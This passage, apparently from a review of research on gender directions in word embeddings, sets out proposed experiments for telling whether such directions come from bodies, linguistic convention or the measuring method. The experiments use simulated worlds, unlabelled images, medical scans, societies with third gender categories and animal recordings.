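The third explanation, that the method of measurement creates the agreement, needs a separate test in which the two models are scored with different word lists. Models scored with the same lists can agree because of the lists. If this explanation were correct, models scored with different lists would be less likely to agree, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence against it.

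### Observations that would separate the explanations

Ramidi and Scharp propose using simulated worlds in which researchers know and control the underlying facts. For gender, researchers could generate simulated people, have a program write descriptions of them, train embeddings on the descriptions and look for a gender direction. They could vary the bodies and the language separately.

| Simulated people | Simulated language | What a strong direction would indicate |
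|---|---|---|
| Two body types | No gendered words | Regularities in bodies are enough |
| One body type | Two pronouns, assigned by lottery | A convention is enough |
| One body type | No gendered words | The measuring method creates it |

In the worlds without gendered words, researchers would compare two groups of names. They could divide the names by body type in the first world, but would have to divide them at random in the last. The theory of word embeddings already suggests that the random division would produce a direction. The relative strength of the body-type direction is unknown and would depend on how often the descriptions mention bodies. Setting that frequency realistically would be the hardest part of the experiment.

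Researchers could use real images to test whether bodies and appearance are enough outside a simulation. They would train a model on pictures of people without captions or labels and see whether it separated women from men. They could then match its groups to words using only the pattern of similarities within each model. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study that did this for ordinary objects. It matched ten image categories to their names with up to 100% accuracy in a small trial, and a larger version classified images correctly 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

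Matching is harder with only two groups, because swapping them may leave the similarities almost unchanged. The program would have to rely on related things such as beards, dresses and jobs. Researchers could separate anatomy from fashion by repeating the experiment with medical scans, which show no clothes or hairstyles. A division that appeared in photographs but not in scans would suggest that the model had learned how people present themselves.

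Researchers could test how many gender categories models learn by using text by people who recognise a further category, such as hijras in India or fa'afafine in Samoa. They would need to let the data determine the number of groups. If a third group appeared in these texts but not in others, that would be evidence that models learn a society's categories. Finding two groups everywhere would be harder to interpret, because a small third group is easy to miss.

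Animals would provide the best test of whether models discover sex, because animals have no writing conventions. Ramidi and Scharp suggest comparing models of human data with neural or behavioural recordings from other primates. More broadly, researchers could train models on unlabelled videos and sounds of many species. Male and female mallards look very different, whereas male and female crows look much alike. If models pick out sex because it helps predict the data, the division should be prominent for mallards and faint for crows. If it were equally prominent for both, the researchers should suspect that their choice of recordings had put it there.
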